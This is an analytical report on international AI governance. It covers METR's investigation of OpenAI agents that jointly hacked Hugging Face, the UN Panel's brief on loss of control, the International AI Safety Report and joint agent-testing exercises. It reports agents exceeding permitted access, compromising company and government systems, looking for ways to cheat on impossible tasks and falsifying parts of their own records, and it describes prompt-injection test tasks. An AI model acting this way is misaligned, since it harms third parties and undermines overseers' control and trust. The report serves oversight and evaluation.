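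The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. It also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and saw no sign that this had distorted the overall picture.

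Nobody can repeat the episode to settle the remaining doubts, because an unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI says it has deactivated that model and closed it to research. Outsiders therefore can't measure the reported behaviour themselves.

Even the rate within the original test is uncertain, because METR gives the total number of agents launched only as "at least tens of thousands", and OpenAI redacted some of the figures. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. If the total was 20,000 or more, at most 6% of the agents used the board.

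OpenAI released its own report at about the same time. METR had not seen it before publication and did not check its claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning, which left METR's excerpts as the main public evidence of it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The commenter suggested that if companies refused, legislators should consider compelling them after sufficiently serious incidents.

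### Which claims in the brief rest on which evidence

The Panel published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, 26 days after METR's report. The Panel's summary lists the brief's sources as disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. A UN News story, republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), gives more details of the brief. Comparing the brief's claims with what METR examined gives a fairly clear idea of where each claim came from.

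| Claim | Likely basis | Check by someone outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | METR's analysis of OpenAI's records | METR, during its six days |
| Some agents risked their own scores to help the group | METR's reading of the transcripts | METR; readers can see only excerpts |
| Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Disclosures by both companies, and METR | Hugging Face, from its own records |
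| Misbehaviour began in May, and agents later compromised part of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's disclosures | Outside METR's scope |
| OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices | The Panel's judgement, based largely on company disclosures | Outside METR's scope |
| Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own | Wider research | Outside METR's scope, but other researchers can check published studies |

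METR's work strongly supports the account of what the agents did during one week in July. It gives much less support to claims about the causes, because the agreed questions left out OpenAI's safeguards and training. The Panel's summary calls the work "an independent investigation" and omits the word "brief", which is in METR's title.

The limits of the evidence may also have shaped the brief's emphasis. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, and so shifted blame away from the company that built and ran it. They attribute this to the Panel's choice of case and framing. But the Panel also had much better evidence about the agents than about the company, since METR could study the agents' reasoning in detail but had no mandate to assess the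 decisions of the people supervising them. The Panel also addressed the company's part in its press release, calling the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", although it describes the agents' behaviour as the graver concern.

Tucker and colleagues also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motive. The Panel explained in a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it later wrote that some agents "willingly" took risks for the group. The critics are right that the note does not cover every such phrase. However, their view that the written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context seems too dismissive. The transcripts also record the agents' actions, so an investigator can check whether an agent carried out a plan it had written.

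### What happened and what might happen

The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In its brief, the Panel distinguishes what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do through the same mechanisms. It says that stopping these agents does not prove that humans could stop more capable ones, but it does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

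The Panel notes that some experts consider human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. Tucker and colleagues also object to this, which they regard as a presumed neutrality that serves to justify concern about a contested scenario when corporate liability would already be reason enough to act. They may be right about what governments need in order to act, but that doesn't make the Panel's description of the disagreement inaccurate, and leaving the scenario out would also have taken a side.

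The Panel's mandate is non-prescriptive, so it reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. They include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Governments with very different regulatory systems can therefore use the same document, but the Panel still has to choose which options to describe and how much to criticise each.

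For example, the Panel calls civil liability an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, but then raises difficulties with proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues see in this a preference for technical fixes over liability. A legislator drafting a liability law could equally use the passage as a list of problems to solve.

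### Publishing an unedited version

The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the Panel did so to make it available to world leaders gathering in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The Panel said it would post updated versions at the same link and list the earlier ones below.

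At the UN, this label normally means that the organisation's editors have not edited the document. It does not show whether the document had scientific review, and the press release does not mention any review by outside scientists. The brief came out 26 days after METR's report, which left little time for one. The Panel made the brief more relevant to the leaders by publishing before they met, but it probably lost some credibility with readers who expect peer review.

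### How much comparing sources helps

The Panel's account of the incident depends on material that the two companies released or allowed METR to release. Comparing several sources is a good way to check that material when the sources have separate records. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion and no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so OpenAI would have struggled to deny what happened on Hugging Face's servers.

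The comparison is weaker for events inside OpenAI, because METR and OpenAI both worked from OpenAI's records. If OpenAI had left something out of both what it published and what it gave METR, the Panel could have compared the documents without noticing. METR's test with 100 random messages reduces that concern for one message board in one week, but not for the earlier misbehaviour in training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

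Some of the best corroboration comes from tests independent of OpenAI's records. IST describes a 4 August report in which the UK's AI Security Institute documented 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own cyber tests. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic separately reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

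The British institute's tests did not reproduce OpenAI's, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. But the institute is a government body, and it ran the tests, held the records and published the results. The Panel could therefore be fairly confident that agents from more than one company sometimes act outside their permitted limits. It had much less evidence to explain why OpenAI's agents did so on this scale.

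### How the finding changed on the way

METR wrote that some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group. In the Panel's brief, these agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all", which they called a "sacrifice". UN News reported that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group's benefit. Each version recognisably paraphrases the one before, but the last could make a diplomat think the agents had chosen to be destroyed.

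UN News also dated the hack of Hugging Face to "between May and July", the period the Panel had given for the whole series of misbehaviour. The attack itself took a few days in July. The UN News headline reads that the Panel "calls for stronger safeguards", but the brief contains no recommendations. This mistake is understandable, because the press release quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." A journalist on a deadline is unlikely to separate a member's opinion from the Panel's findings when both are in the same document.

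The press release and the UN News story also leave out two conditions of the test. According to METR, the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and METR thinks these impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test. A minister would need to know about these conditions to judge how likely ordinary office agents are to do the same, though they do not excuse the agents' behaviour.

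By October, others were citing the Panel as their source on the incident. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, credits the Panel with detailing how the agents had attacked Hugging Face. That credit is accurate, but it omits that the details came largely from OpenAI's records.

### The Security Council on 23 September

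France held the Council's presidency in September and convened a ministerial-level briefing on frontier AI risk, which its foreign minister chaired. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of more capable AI, such as a loss of human control. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio attended.

France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible. That argument concerns people misusing AI, so it did not depend on the Panel's brief, which is about agents acting against the intentions of the people running them.

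Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning matches the American objection to the Panel at the appointment vote in February. China, which had voted for the appointments, took the opposite position. The brief could inform this disagreement but could hardly resolve it, because a government can accept every finding about the agents and still prefer to deal with them domestically.

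The brief came out two days before the meeting, too late to arrange a ministerial session around it. Governments also had other reasons to worry. Guterres had named runaway AI as an existential threat days before the Assembly's session opened, and on the day of the Council meeting Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. That week, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI. The brief gave delegates a recent account from a UN scientific body, and some may have changed their speeches because of it, but the sequence of events does not show that any government changed its position.

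US authorities had already reacted to the companies' own disclosures. IST reports that by 6 August a House subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general had instructed the company to preserve its records. The Panel cannot issue such an instruction, but its later work depended on records that OpenAI could otherwise have deleted in the normal course of business. An order to preserve evidence may therefore matter as much to a scientific panel as to a court.

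### The US–China arrangement and the Barbados summit

The United States and China also made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow" deal on AI incidents that week. The Center lists it separately from the UN's universal processes and from coalitions of like-minded states. Most notable AI models come from these two countries, so even a narrow deal would involve the governments closest to most of the developers. Other countries would benefit less unless Washington and Beijing shared what they learned. The United States evidently objects less to a bilateral deal on incidents than to anything it regards as global governance. There is no evidence that the Panel's brief led to the deal, and negotiating one would normally take more than a few days.

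A clearer response to the brief came from Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission. *When AI Agents Cross the Line*, published on 3 October 2026, starts from the Panel's warning and considers what it means for human rights. It shows that within twelve days the brief had reached a national institution in a country with no frontier AI company, but not that policy changed as a result.

On 23 November, two months after the brief, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses,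 so that countries could learn from one another. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to include countries around the world.

The request for transparency closely resembles the brief's finding that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The Panel had also reviewed incident reporting, among other practices. Guterres may well have taken the idea from the brief. But he could also have found it elsewhere, since other industries have shared reports of near misses for decades, and IST had asked in August what a standard disclosure form for AI incidents should look like.

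The summit's outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Capacity-building was easier to agree on, as it had been at the first Dialogue.

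Neither the brief nor Guterres's request obliges any state to negotiate, because the resolution that created the Panel has no provision that would trigger negotiations. His deadline is November 2027, six months after the second Dialogue and two months after the opening of the Assembly session that may decide whether the Panel continues.

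## The AI summits, the International AI Safety Report and joint model testing

Before the UN had either of its AI bodies, a smaller group of governments had started its own policy track. The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank, Bletchley concentrated on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, and complemented work on broader social questions at the UN, the OECD and elsewhere. The emphasis has since moved, and the name has changed from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Impact Summit in India. The New Delhi summit was also the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

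Two sources of evidence developed alongside the summits. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for an assessment synthesizing existing evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report (the Report). A network of national AI institutes also produces its own measurement data by running joint tests.

### Who writes the Report

As host of the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the Report. He now also co-chairs the UN Panel. The procedures for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair the power to decide the scope, appoint the writers and settle the final wording.

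More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members. These advisers comment on drafts, and Bengio and colleagues describe their role as "technical feedback only". Some advisers are closer to government than others. The panel's July 2025 membership list includes Canada's chief science adviser and a computer science professor from São Paulo, while Australia had yet to nominate anyone. The advisers are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, which gives the Report a way to reach national governments outside the summits.

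Britain has more influence over the process than the other countries do. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) provides much of the secretariat, and the British state owns the Report's copyright. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat advises the chair on who should write the Report and coordinates the edits after the advisers have commented. A government that distrusted Britain would have some reason to ask who handles the drafts, although none of this lets a British minister rewrite a finding.

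### How the writers handle comments and dissent

Outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so reviewers can't overrule them.

The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition came from 18 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They can correct mistakes about their own products, but they can also press for more favourable wording. Under the 2024 procedures, contributors' interests should be transparent, but the writers don't have to publish review comments and their replies. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out what changes a company requested or whether the writers made them.

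According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, the Irish government said it had objected to the treatment of fundamental human rights in earlier drafts, and that the team in the UK addressed the objection in later versions. Susan Leavy, an Irish AI ethicist, also joined the core writing group.

If the advisers disagree, the chair and secretariat try to reach a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. Advisers who still object when they see the near-final version can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix, so a country can dissent without holding up the others.

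### Why governments do not approve the text

A UK government announcement in 2024 said that the guiding principles drew on best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC. But governments do not approve the Report line by line, as they do IPCC summaries. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

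The timetable alone would have made it difficult for governments to approve the report sentence by sentence. Britain published the procedures on 1 February 2024 and wanted a first version by the end of June. That version came out in May, in time for the Seoul summit. Around 30 governments would have had about three months to appoint advisers, wait for a draft and agree on its wording.

Requiring unanimous approval would also have given each government bargaining power, which the United States might have used in 2026. It backed the first edition of the Report but declined to back the second, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, an equitablefutures blog post that relies on reporting by TIME. Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries with nominees. The Report was published anyway, but under a unanimity rule the United States, which has the most leading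 AI developers, could have delayed publication or traded its consent for softer wording.

The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings. A minister whose nominee only commented on a sentence about loss of control can dispute it at the next summit without the awkwardness of contradicting something the minister had approved.

### Shorter updates

Annual publication is slow for this subject. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. At that rate of change, the figure will mislead anyone who reads it eleven months after publication. The 2026 edition covers only evidence published before December 2025, so its newest sources were about two months old when it appeared.

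*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, gives the pace of AI development as the reason for adding shorter "Key Updates" to the Report. According to the article, when the first edition came out, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications. By the first update, in October 2025, millions of people used them every day.

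The first update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It kept the backing of the same 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, which would have been much harder if all of them had needed to approve the text. A second update covered risk management, including how three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

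### What ministers declared in New Delhi

Britain's AI minister promised in a foreword that India would showcase the Report's 2026 edition at its summit in New Delhi, so the summit is a fair place to look for the Report's influence. The declaration that governments endorsed there, available from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18)* (2026), does not mention the Report. The two are close on some subjects, but the declaration does not address others.

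| Subject | The Report, early February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Probably under 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | Affordable access is important; notes a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources |
| Jobs | Signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | Notes voluntary principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
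| Company safeguards | Mostly voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write practices into law | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks" |
| Safety testing | Harder to do reliably, because models more often tell tests from real use | Benchmarks appear only as part of a voluntary platform for sharing tools |
| Biological weapons | Developers could not exclude that new models would help novices | No mention |
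| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas | No mention |

The Report's sentence about loss of control predates the Hugging Face breach by five months, and ministers in New Delhi did not yet have that example to consider.

They had the Report. In his foreword to it, Ashwini Vaishnaw, IT minister of the host country, India, praised its coverage of model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises a specified safeguard if a model reaches a specified capability. The declaration his government negotiated includes none of these.

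Timing explains part of this. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a revised draft dated 10 February, which already contains the paragraph on secure and trusted AI exactly as governments later endorsed it. The Report had been out for only about a week, so diplomats had probably settled most of that paragraph before their experts could read 150 pages and propose changes. The summit held a session on the Report on 20 February, the day after the date in the declaration.

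I doubt that an earlier Report would have changed much, since diplomats already had the 2025 edition and its updates. The declaration's 89 endorsers are 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. A text that all of them accept will be general, and voluntary measures are the easiest to agree on. The United States endorsed the declaration in the same month that it declined to back the Report.

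At the session on 20 February, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that policymakers have to turn safety findings into workable standards, regulations and laws. She warned that badly aimed measures may slow innovation and give citizens a false sense of protection. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report, both saw a missing step between the evidence and legislation. Scientists could provide it by setting out possible policies and their likely consequences, without choosing among them.

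That seems a sensible addition, though it would make the writers' job more political. Someone would have to decide which options to include, and the Report's rules against policy recommendations would not determine that choice.

### The network of national institutes

The other evidence track began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which nominates an adviser to the Report, is not a member.

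At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name omits "safety" and describes work that a government can support without taking a position on how dangerous AI is, which may have helped to keep the United States in the network. NIST, the American standards agency, published its own notice of the network's agreed practices, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, around the time Washington declined to back the Report.

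The network's members compare methods, write guidance for evaluators and run joint tests. The network does not license models or decide whether a company may release one.

### First exercise: one model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with publicly downloadable weights. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in several languages).

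The model and the benchmarks were therefore the same for everyone. The remaining differences came from choices each team made while running the test, and Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains how the teams recorded them. One choice was the "temperature", which controls the randomness of a model's answers. At zero, the model picks the most probable output at each step. Another was the maximum length of an answer. If one institute cuts answers off earlier than another, a model that reasons at length may not reach the solution, and the two institutes will record different scores for the same ability. The teams also documented how they worded their prompts.

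Technical staff met every week to coordinate, even though the three benchmarks were publicly available. NIST acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning good models already scored close to the maximum. The members accepted this because they wanted to learn how to test jointly, not to produce new results. However, saturation also makes differences between institutes harder to see. If a model can answer nearly every question, a poor choice of settings may lower its score by only a point or two, but the same choice could lower it much more on a difficult test.

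### Second exercise: the same safeguards in different languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the network presented at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise's purpose as finding out whether and how test results change with the language of the test.

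The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The participants assessed how well models' safeguards held in each language, how good the refusals were, and how reliably an AI model could judge the answers. They tried to keep the method consistent by using the same guidelines for translating prompts, applying the criteria and annotating answers by hand.

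Language is harder to control than temperature because two faithful translations of a request can differ in politeness, slang or legal meaning, and any of these might affect whether a model refuses. The exercise also relied on a single AI judge, so an error by that judge in one language could look like a weakness in the model under test. For the third exercise, the network added a second judge, collected more detailed human annotations and translated the instructions for the agents and judges as well as the tasks.

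### Third exercise: agents

The third exercise, whose findings the network published in July 2025, moved from chat to agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the 158 tasks in Singapore's strand, 79 for each risk. Most came from existing public datasets, but ten were new fraud tasks from Kenya. The participants translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. If both agents attempted every task in all nine languages, there were 2,844 runs to assess.

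The tasks came in three kinds:

- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- A user makes an innocent request, but a file that the agent opens contains hidden instructions to send private data or money to someone else. The agent passes if it does not carry them out, but fails if it refuses the innocent request.
- A user makes an innocent request that is vague or unknowingly risky, such as posting a set of tweets when one contains a password. The agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

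The organisers kept most of the set-up constant. Every agent used the same simple scaffold, and the tools only imitated real ones, so no money or data was transferred. Some of the original datasets used a language model to invent the tools' responses. The organisers replaced those simulated tools with hand-written ones because invented responses would have varied from run to run, making it impossible to tell whether a different result came from the language or the tool.

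The report identifies the agents only as Model A, a larger model with closed weights, and Model B, a smaller one with open weights. Two other models acted as judges, one of which supported only English, according to its developer. People then annotated the runs, and the organisers calculated how often each judge's verdicts differed from the human annotations. The annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them to agree and made the judges look more accurate than they were.

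The main measure of an agent's safety was its pass rate, which also reflected the agent's competence and some technical problems. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use its tools on a vaguely worded task. The formula also divides passes by all tasks, including those that annotators could not assess. A minister could therefore easily misread a pass rate of 40% as meaning that the agent did something dangerous in the other 60% of tasks.

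With 158 tasks, sampling error would also put a 95% margin of nearly 8 points on either side of that 40%. Comparisons between languages can be more precise because every language uses the same tasks, but a gap of two or three points would still be weak evidence that a model is less safe in Korean than in French.

In the cybersecurity strand, three members ran the evaluations themselves. One was the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The report also analyses variations in the prompts and bugs in the virtual machines (the simulated computers on which the agents worked), since both can change a model's score even when the model stays the same.

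South Korea and Singapore have also run a smaller joint test. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes their test of whether agents could complete multi-step tasks in settings such as customer service without leaking sensitive data.

### Comparing measurements between countries

These exercises test international agreement less than the phrase "joint testing" suggests. In the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore ran the main tests on its own software and sent the results to the other participants for analysis, while France and South Korea ran variations. Running the main tests on one setup was a good way to compare languages because it removed differences in equipment and settings, but it could not show whether France and Singapore would get the same result if each had tested the model independently.

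The first exercise came closer to answering that question, but it used old benchmarks and a model that anyone could download. A dispute between governments would more likely involve a closed model, a difficult test and a result that one of them disliked.

Human judgement also makes the results harder to compare across languages. Participants analysed the results in the languages they knew, using annotation guides from Singapore, and the organisers acknowledge that the intent behind a task can be open to interpretation. If an agent scores worse in Telugu than in French, the model may behave differently in Telugu, or the people marking the Telugu runs may be stricter. Bilingual annotators could separate the two explanations by marking a shared sample in both languages.

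Even so, the institutes learned from the exercises which details they have to fix or write down to compare results meaningfully, and the network included these lessons in its guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluators should state their objective in advance, make their methods repeatable, report uncertainty and check transcripts for faults. The members did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be, or on how much to disclose when a published method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

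The network had completed its first best-practice document by the time it met in Seoul in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers the settings used to generate answers, the criteria for scoring them, and ways of drawing out a model's full ability. Further guidance on agents is to follow.

### Did ministers get anything they could use?

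The network presented its second exercise in Paris and planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit, so its work was physically close to ministers. But Seah and colleagues state that they mainly wanted to find out how to test agents, rather than to focus on test results or model capabilities. The models' names were withheld, so ministers could not have used the results to decide whether a particular product was safe enough for a tax office.

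Officials who write testing standards and companies that audit AI systems could use them. The best-practice document is for third-party evaluators like these companies. This work is useful, but it reaches a minister only after someone else has applied it to a decision. In a paper for the network, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change the next step. The three joint exercises were not designed around a ministerial decision in this way.

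The Singapore Consensus is easier for a ministry to use, although it contains no test results. Singapore's government organised a conference in April 2025, where researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety research, and a second one in May 2026. The updated document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They took part as individuals, but their employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The Consensus therefore brought together people from American and Chinese developers, which the network of institutes cannot do through its own membership.

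The contributors describe the document as complementing the Report by focusing on what to research next. They sort its priorities into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

A short note then regroups the technical priorities under headings that a ministry would recognise, such as child safety, consumer protection and cyber misuse. Under child safety, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and easily removed safeguards. An official can learn from this that a common standard may help more than another research grant. The contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that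 better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

### The proposal to divide the work

In August 2024, before the first full edition of the Report, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered who should assess AI for the world in the long run. In a paper that followed a workshop that July, they credited the British-led report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Their central proposal was to divide international assessment between a fast, independent scientific report and a broad UN process. This could combine the speed of a small team, which represents few governments, with the wider representation of the UN, which takes longer.

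The division of subject matter has followed the proposal fairly closely. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. The previous edition had also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The Panel covers a wider range of subjects. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains in the Panel's first report, from AI science and the economy to culture and child safety.

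The division by speed is less clear, because the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach showed that the UN body can also work quickly. That brief was about loss of control, which the Report also covers. Some overlap is useful, because two groups that reach the same conclusion separately are more convincing than one. But Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, and both rely on much of the same published research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent groups.

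The UN process also gives governments less say over the science than some of the people behind the idea later recommended. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* called for working groups to report twice a year and an expert committee to draft an annual report. To encourage political support, an advisory council could then have revised the wording by a two-thirds majority and added dissenting footnotes. The General Assembly created no such council, so the Panel's assessments, like the Report, reach governments as finished texts.

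Governments discuss the results in several places, not only at the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* counts the first Dialogue among several gatherings in roughly six weeks of 2026, including a G7 summit where AI executives joined the leaders' discussions, and preparations for China's own AI conference in Shanghai.

The Report, the independent half of the plan, still has no permanent host. In early 2025, the UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Report's secretariat until they settled on a suitable international one. When the second edition came out a year later, the secretariat was still in Britain's AI Security Institute.

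## Company reports to the OECD under the G7 Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created a questionnaire that asks organisations developing or using advanced AI how they manage its risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report both use evidence that companies have published, but neither has a form for companies to submit evidence about themselves.

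### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of that year, it had produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an assessment by researchers from two American think tanks (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that the G7 committed in March 2024 to monitoring how companies applied the code, with the OECD's help. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the digital policy group CAIDP, records that 20 organisations in 10 countries tested a questionnaire that summer. The OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025.

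The questionnaire asks for less than the code does. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), one of the code's actions asks developers to share their evaluation reports and what they know about their systems' risks and dangerous capabilities. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks how an organisation shares the outcome of its evaluations and whether its public documents include test results, so a company can answer both questions fully without reporting any results.

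The 39 questions cover seven subjects: identifying risks, managing them and keeping systems secure, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Some are specific, such as whether the organisation has a programme to detect insider threats. But Bogen and colleagues found that many amounted to "Does your organization do X?", which encouraged companies to confirm they had a policy without explaining what it involved.

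The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in May 2026, after participants asked for clearer guidance and a simpler format. Companies now answer most questions by ticking boxes. The form also separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use them, and has new questions about AI agents.

Tick-boxes make it easy to count how many companies follow a practice, but they don't show how well each company does it. A company can tick the box for independent red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, whether it hired a contractor for a day or gave a government institute access for months. The form has a question on whether a national AI institute took part, and space to explain who decides to release a model and what evidence they need. Respondents can also name the metrics they use, but there is no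 field for the model's version or its scores.

### What the OECD checks

In the first cycle, the OECD confirmed that each organisation was in an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links. It did not assess whether the answers were true. Organisations had to attest that their answers were accurate, and the OECD could ask for supporting information that was not public. It could also remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its report, but the rules made nobody responsible for looking for inconsistencies, which weakened the penalty.

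The OECD now states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. It also forbids organisations to include confidential or proprietary information. This ban is sensible for a public website, but it excludes much of the evidence that governments lack. For example, a company cannot include an unpublished test result that it regards as proprietary.

### Who reports

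The OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 by the end of November.

| Country | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
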